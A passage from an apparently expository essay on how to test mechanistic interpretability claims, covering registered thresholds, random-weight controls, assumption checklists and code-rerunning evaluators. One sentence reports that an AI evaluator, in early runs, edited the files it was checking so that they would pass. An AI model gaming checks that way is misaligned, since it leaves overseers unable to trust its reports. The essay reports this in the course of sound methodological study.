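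Nadaf emphasises that in ten other combinations, steering worked even though the answer could not be found with the lens. An obvious excuse is that the lens is a poor instrument, because earlier layers may store the answer in a form that the output step can't read. Nadaf tested this by training a small network to read the answer from the activations. This worked in five of the ten cases, so the excuse seems right for those five.

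### Thresholds that stop testing anything

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds before analysing a small transformer trained on strings of brackets. The thresholds specify how closely a description of the network must match its outputs, its weights, the effects of patching its components and the loss after ablating them. McCann argues that a claim which misses such a threshold "cannot be silently re-scoped to a weaker form".

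The description's average mismatch on outputs was 0.000174, which exceeded the limit of 0.0001. McCann reported a near miss, kept the limit and traced most of the mismatch to the output that counts nesting depth.

The other three bars were met, but only because McCann changed the plan. McCann had intended to write the description by hand, but instead used the trained network itself, with labels added, so the weights were bound to match. McCann also replaced the planned method for predicting the effects of components. Across five networks, its predictions had correlated with the measured effects at between −0.63 and 0.59, and the bar required more than 0.99. The new method's predictions must equal the measured ablation effects, apart from small numerical errors. The threshold stayed at 0.99, but the new method was certain to meet it. McCann says these three passes are trivial.

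The pass thresholds became informative again when McCann used the description of one network to predict four others trained on the same task. Three of the four predictions met the threshold for outputs, but all four missed the threshold for weights by a factor of at least 264. The predicted effects of components correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69.

McCann proposes that the networks compute the same function but store information along different directions, related by a rotation. The new prediction is that a sparse autoencoder trained on one network should fail on another but work again after a single rotation of the activations. McCann found that this prediction held in the small networks and in nine versions of Pythia-70m.

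The autoencoder's high scores are weaker evidence than they appear. In the small networks, it explained 97.6% to 99.0% of the variance in the rotated activations, but it also explained 94% to 98% of the variance in random noise with the same mean and covariance. A stricter test is whether the same features respond to the same tokens. In the Pythia networks, rotating the activations raised this correlation from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, so the rotation accounts for only part of the difference. Even with the rotation, the comparison of weights missed its threshold by a factor of about 280.

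### Predicting networks that do not exist yet

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud (2026) proposes a stricter sequence called Predict–Intervene–Validate. Researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, then test it blind on new networks. Next, they intervene on the proposed mechanism at several strengths, with controls. Finally, they check whether the claim holds in a new setting without retuning.

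Bugaud tried this on a claim about simple recurrent networks, which read their input one step at a time. On 300 new networks, 97.8% of the rule's positive predictions were correct, and it found 92.0% of the true cases. Thirteen of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds.

Reporting the 13 failures helps because a reader who knew only about the two hypotheses that survived couldn't allow for the number tried. The procedure is harder to apply to a claim about particular heads in GPT-2 small, because nobody can draw 300 new copies of that network. New prompts are the nearest substitute, but they are a weaker test.

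### What registration leaves open

Registering a prediction doesn't make its auxiliary assumptions true. If someone had registered the prediction that ablating the name movers would at least halve the logit difference, the 5% fall could still have meant either that the claim was false or that other components had compensated for the ablation.

Researchers can plan for a likely excuse in advance. They might commit to looking for backup heads if the logit difference falls too little, freezing those heads at their normal outputs and repeating the ablation, and to dropping the claim if the fall is still less than half. In Gong and colleagues' later figures, the logit difference fell by only a third with the backups frozen, so the claim would have failed even with the excuse granted. A defender could still point to the negative heads' weaker opposition, but readers would see that this was a second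 excuse, offered after the first had been tested.

Researchers need freedom to explore before they commit to predictions. Nobody could have registered a prediction about backup heads before suspecting that they existed. But a researcher can explore freely on one set of prompts, then commit to a prediction before looking at another. Strict tests can also lead to new ideas, as when McCann's rotation idea came out of failed tests.

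### Controls that a false claim should fail

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found activity that seemed to predict the pictures' emotional content. They had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, several patterns in its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe could partly predict whether it was.

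The simplest remedy is to run the same method on a network with the same architecture but random weights, and to discount anything it finds there. Méloux and colleagues applied such a test to probing and found that it eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller, though they still call the test a very low bar.

Comparison with an untrained network is most useful for testing methods flexible enough to find structure anywhere, such as the alignment maps that scored 100% on the IOI task in untrained models. It is less useful for testing claims based on ablation. An untrained network can't do the IOI task, so ablation has no behaviour to destroy, and even a poorly chosen circuit in a trained network will look better by comparison.

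Nadaf used a more demanding control, training a second reader on shuffled answers to see how well it could score without learning anything about the inputs. When the task was to name an object's colour, the real reader had the right answer among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time. The one trained on shuffled answers had it 88% to 99% of the time, because there are few common colours and guessing them all is enough. Without this control, Nadaf would have recorded a success on all six models.

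In an example from Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles*, the layer 8 MLP scores 0.48 and must beat random vectors by 0.10. It would pass if random vectors scored 0.30 but fail if they scored 0.40. The page also calls for comparisons with an untrained model and with other tasks.

A second method is a good control only if it can fail for different reasons than the first. Suppose each of two tests has a 20% chance of passing a false claim. If their errors are unrelated, both will pass it 4% of the time, but if both errors come from the same bad assumption, the figure could be as high as 20%. For example, backup heads can distort the results of both zero ablation and mean ablation, but not those of the copying test on a single head's weights.

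Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence if the researcher produces it by revising the description. The five methods McCann used to describe each component exposed faults in the handwritten description, which included only 15 neurons although the network used all 256 in each layer. McCann then revised the description to include every neuron. That was probably the right correction, but the methods' agreement afterwards is not independent support for the new description.

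### Assumptions on the record

Lin and Liu want every paper that makes a causal claim to do five things:

1. State in the abstract that the claim is causal.
2. Name the strategy that connects the experiment to the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons to believe them.
4. For each core assumption, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
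5. Discuss how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

Listing assumptions in advance makes it harder to invent an excuse after a failure. The IOI paper's list would have included the assumption that patching does not activate parallel circuits. The paper would then have named compensation as a risk and described a test for it, and readers could have judged the 5% result against that test. Lin and Liu's model is econometrics, where stating assumptions made disputes easier to conduct, though it did not end them. (They also complain that Wang and colleagues never engaged with Makelov and colleagues' concern about parallel pathways, which is unfair, since that paper came out a year later.)

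The norm applies only to papers that use causal language, so an author can avoid it by describing a result instead of claiming a cause. Lin and Liu partly close this loophole by rejecting wording that could be read either way. Someone who writes that a head "is involved in" a behaviour would have to say whether the claim is causal or descriptive.

Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-item checklist. Researchers using it state what they measured, which rung of the causal ladder their method reaches, which rung their claim needs, and whether the method's rung is at least as high as the claim's. They also state which alternatives remain, which settings they varied, and where the claim stops applying. The last two items make it harder to narrow a claim after it is challenged, because its limits are already written down.

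But no item covers what result would refute the claim or how large an effect it predicts. If the method falls short of the claim, the researcher can weaken the claim instead of strengthening the method, so changing "implements" to "influences" would satisfy every item. The checklist would work better alongside a registered threshold.

Neither proposal includes a trial showing that it changes what researchers do. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could end up written for show, and Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. One way to spot a rote answer is to ask whether it would fit any other paper, as "We assume the metric captures the behaviour" would. An answer like "We assume the ablation doesn't make the model prefer a third word, and accuracy would fall if it did" is more useful because it is specific to one experiment and could be wrong.

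### Letting other people check

Even an honest author may never learn that someone has undermined a claim. Lan and colleagues observe that many replications, criticisms and negative results appear only in forum threads, chat servers and private messages, where they are easy to lose. They propose a permanent platform that would collect these and link each claim to the assumptions and experiments it depends on. If an assumption proved false, the platform would mark the claim as doubtful and alert the people following it. This would make it harder to keep citing the strong version of a claim after the evidence for it has been undermined. Some critics worry that standards would stifle new methods, and Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision. The platform has no users yet, so nobody knows whether researchers would do the unglamorous work it needs.

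More evidence supports checking a study by running its code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI evaluator that reads an interpretability study, reruns its experiments and tests its findings on new models or data. They applied it to 30 studies, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 written by people. Over 90% of the studies had at least one reproducibility problem, often because the code did not run.

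Some of the problems were gaps between wording and result. One AI agent replicated the IOI work and concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the full model's logit difference, meaning it slightly favored the wrong name. Another study called a circuit important although ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of ablating random components. A third reported a correlation of 0.66 from the first 20 examples without mentioning that it had left out the rest. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72, so the omission didn't make the result look stronger, but readers could not have known that.

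Human experts found 87 failures across the 30 studies. The evaluator caught 67 of these and flagged 51 more. When Bai and colleagues took away its ability to run code, its agreement with the experts dropped from above 80% to about 45%.

The 51 extra issues call for some caution because only one expert reviewed each study, and all the experts had co-written the paper. The evaluator also ran three times and recorded a failure if any run found one, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Some disagreements were about matters such as whether repeated code counts as redundant, which doesn't affect whether a circuit claim is true. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

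Rerunning code is a strong check on the auxiliary assumption that the program did what the paper describes. It can't show that the ablation was a fair test, because the rerun repeats any bad assumptions in the experiment.

### Judging the work by its usefulness

Neel Nanda and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team proposed a different standard in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose measurable tasks where success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, then judge their work by its results on those tasks. This avoids many disputes over circuit explanations. If a method is supposed to detect harmful requests and does no better than a simpler one, it has failed, regardless of how researchers define "contributes to".

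Researchers still have to choose a test under this standard. Lan and colleagues point out that someone has to define what it means for a model to "steer well", and a benchmark may leave out the cases that matter in use. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a substitute task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite sparse-autoencoder probes, which failed when the data changed.

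*The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* contrasts Nanda's view with that of Leo Gao, who defends the longer search for circuits that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao is betting that deeper understanding will carry over when models change. The essay attributes the dispute to the lack of an agreed end goal, which seems right. A company that wants a better filter this year can measure whether it has one, but knowing whether a model will behave well in untested situations requires an explanation that holds outside the benchmark.

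A steering vector can work without confirming the natural explanation of how it works. Adding one of Nadaf's function vectors to the base Llama model made it name capital cities correctly up to 88% of the time, so by a practical standard the vector worked. But Nadaf found little evidence that such vectors add the answer, or something that points towards it. Successful vectors converted into tokens were mostly gibberish, and on this task the logit lens showed almost no trace of the right capital even after steering. Someone who only wanted to steer the model could ignore this, but someone who trusted the natural explanation and built a monitor to look for the answer inside the network would probably miss the intervention.
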